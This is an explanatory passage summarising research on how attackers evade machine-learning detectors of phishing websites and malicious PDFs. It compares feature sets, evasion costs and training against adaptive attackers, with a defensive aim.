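In their phishing study, Allagan and colleagues tested removing only some of the features that are easy to change. They assigned an amount of effort to each change, based on the speed of phishing campaigns, half of which end within 21 hours. Semi-domain features, such as the length of registration, fall between surface and infrastructure features and take 3 or 6 units of effort to change. The attacker could only move features towards the legitimate value.

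They also tried a strict setting in which nobody could make an infrastructure feature look fully legitimate. The last column below shows the share of detected sites that could not evade for 18 units or less:

| Features | Infrastructure | Accuracy, unaltered | Median evasion cost | Could not evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | changeable | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| All 30 | strict | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
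| 8, mostly infrastructure, plus the certificate | changeable | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0% |
| The same 8 | strict | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 17–19% for tree ensembles, 0% for logistic regression |
| 7, surface only | changeable | 86.2–87.1% | 1 | 0% |

Changing one surface feature from phishing to legitimate costs 2 units, so a typical evasion may take only one edit. Restricting the attacker did not change the median evasion cost while low-cost ways to evade detection remained. The sets of seven and eight features are almost the same size, but 62% of sites could evade detection for 1 unit with the seven-feature set, compared with 28% with the eight-feature set.

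The 17–19% were sites that already had a fully legitimate certificate, so the easy change could not help them, and the strict setting blocked the other changes that would have. In exchange, the tree ensembles lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy. A real phisher could also add misleading signs of legitimacy, unlike the simulated attacker, so Allagan and colleagues expect the protected share to shrink or vanish against a more capable attacker. Limiting the attacker's queries helped little. With all 30 features, even an attacker with 50 queries and a budget of 2 units did nearly as well as one with perfect search.

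Features can also become easier to change over time. Website owners can now get certificates free from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, which is partly why the study classes the certificate as a surface feature. When the researchers treated it as a semi-domain feature, the median evasion cost for the eight-feature set was 3 instead of 2. A designer who had chosen the eight features when certificates took more effort would have lost a third of this protection without any change to the detector. Attackers may also find a shortcut to a feature that is hard to change. A phisher who breaks into an old, legitimate website and puts a page there gets the site's age and traffic without having to build them up.

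### Attacks that go around the retained features

Attackers can leave a conserved feature in place and hide it from the detector. Tong and colleagues wrote some keywords in a notation that PDF readers can parse but the PDFRate feature extractor did not recognise. The scripts still ran, but the detector using only conserved features caught none of the files, while the detector trained on all 135 features with the conserved ones held fixed caught 98%.

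Another attack put malicious scripts into benign PDFs at paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not record. Detectors that used only conserved features missed a substantial share of these files. Hidost did nearly 20 points better when it kept its other features and trained with the conserved ones fixed. Retraining on real files altered by EvadeML gave much narrower protection. Under an attack that copies features from benign files, the retrained detectors caught nothing in most cases, while those trained with conserved features fixed caught everything.

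Features that are easy to change can therefore be worth keeping if the detector has trained against an attacker who changes them. An attacker who has hidden the script still has to make the rest of the file look benign. The same reasoning applies to an intruder who logs in to a network with a stolen password. The port, the protocol and the server's replies may all look normal, and the only visible sign may be unusual timing or volume. A designer who kept only hard-to-change features would have discarded that information.

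Designers also have to repeat the search for conserved features as attacks change, because it can only find features that its sample files depend on. Four of SL2013's eight conserved features involve JavaScript, but about 14% of the malicious files in the test data didn't use it.
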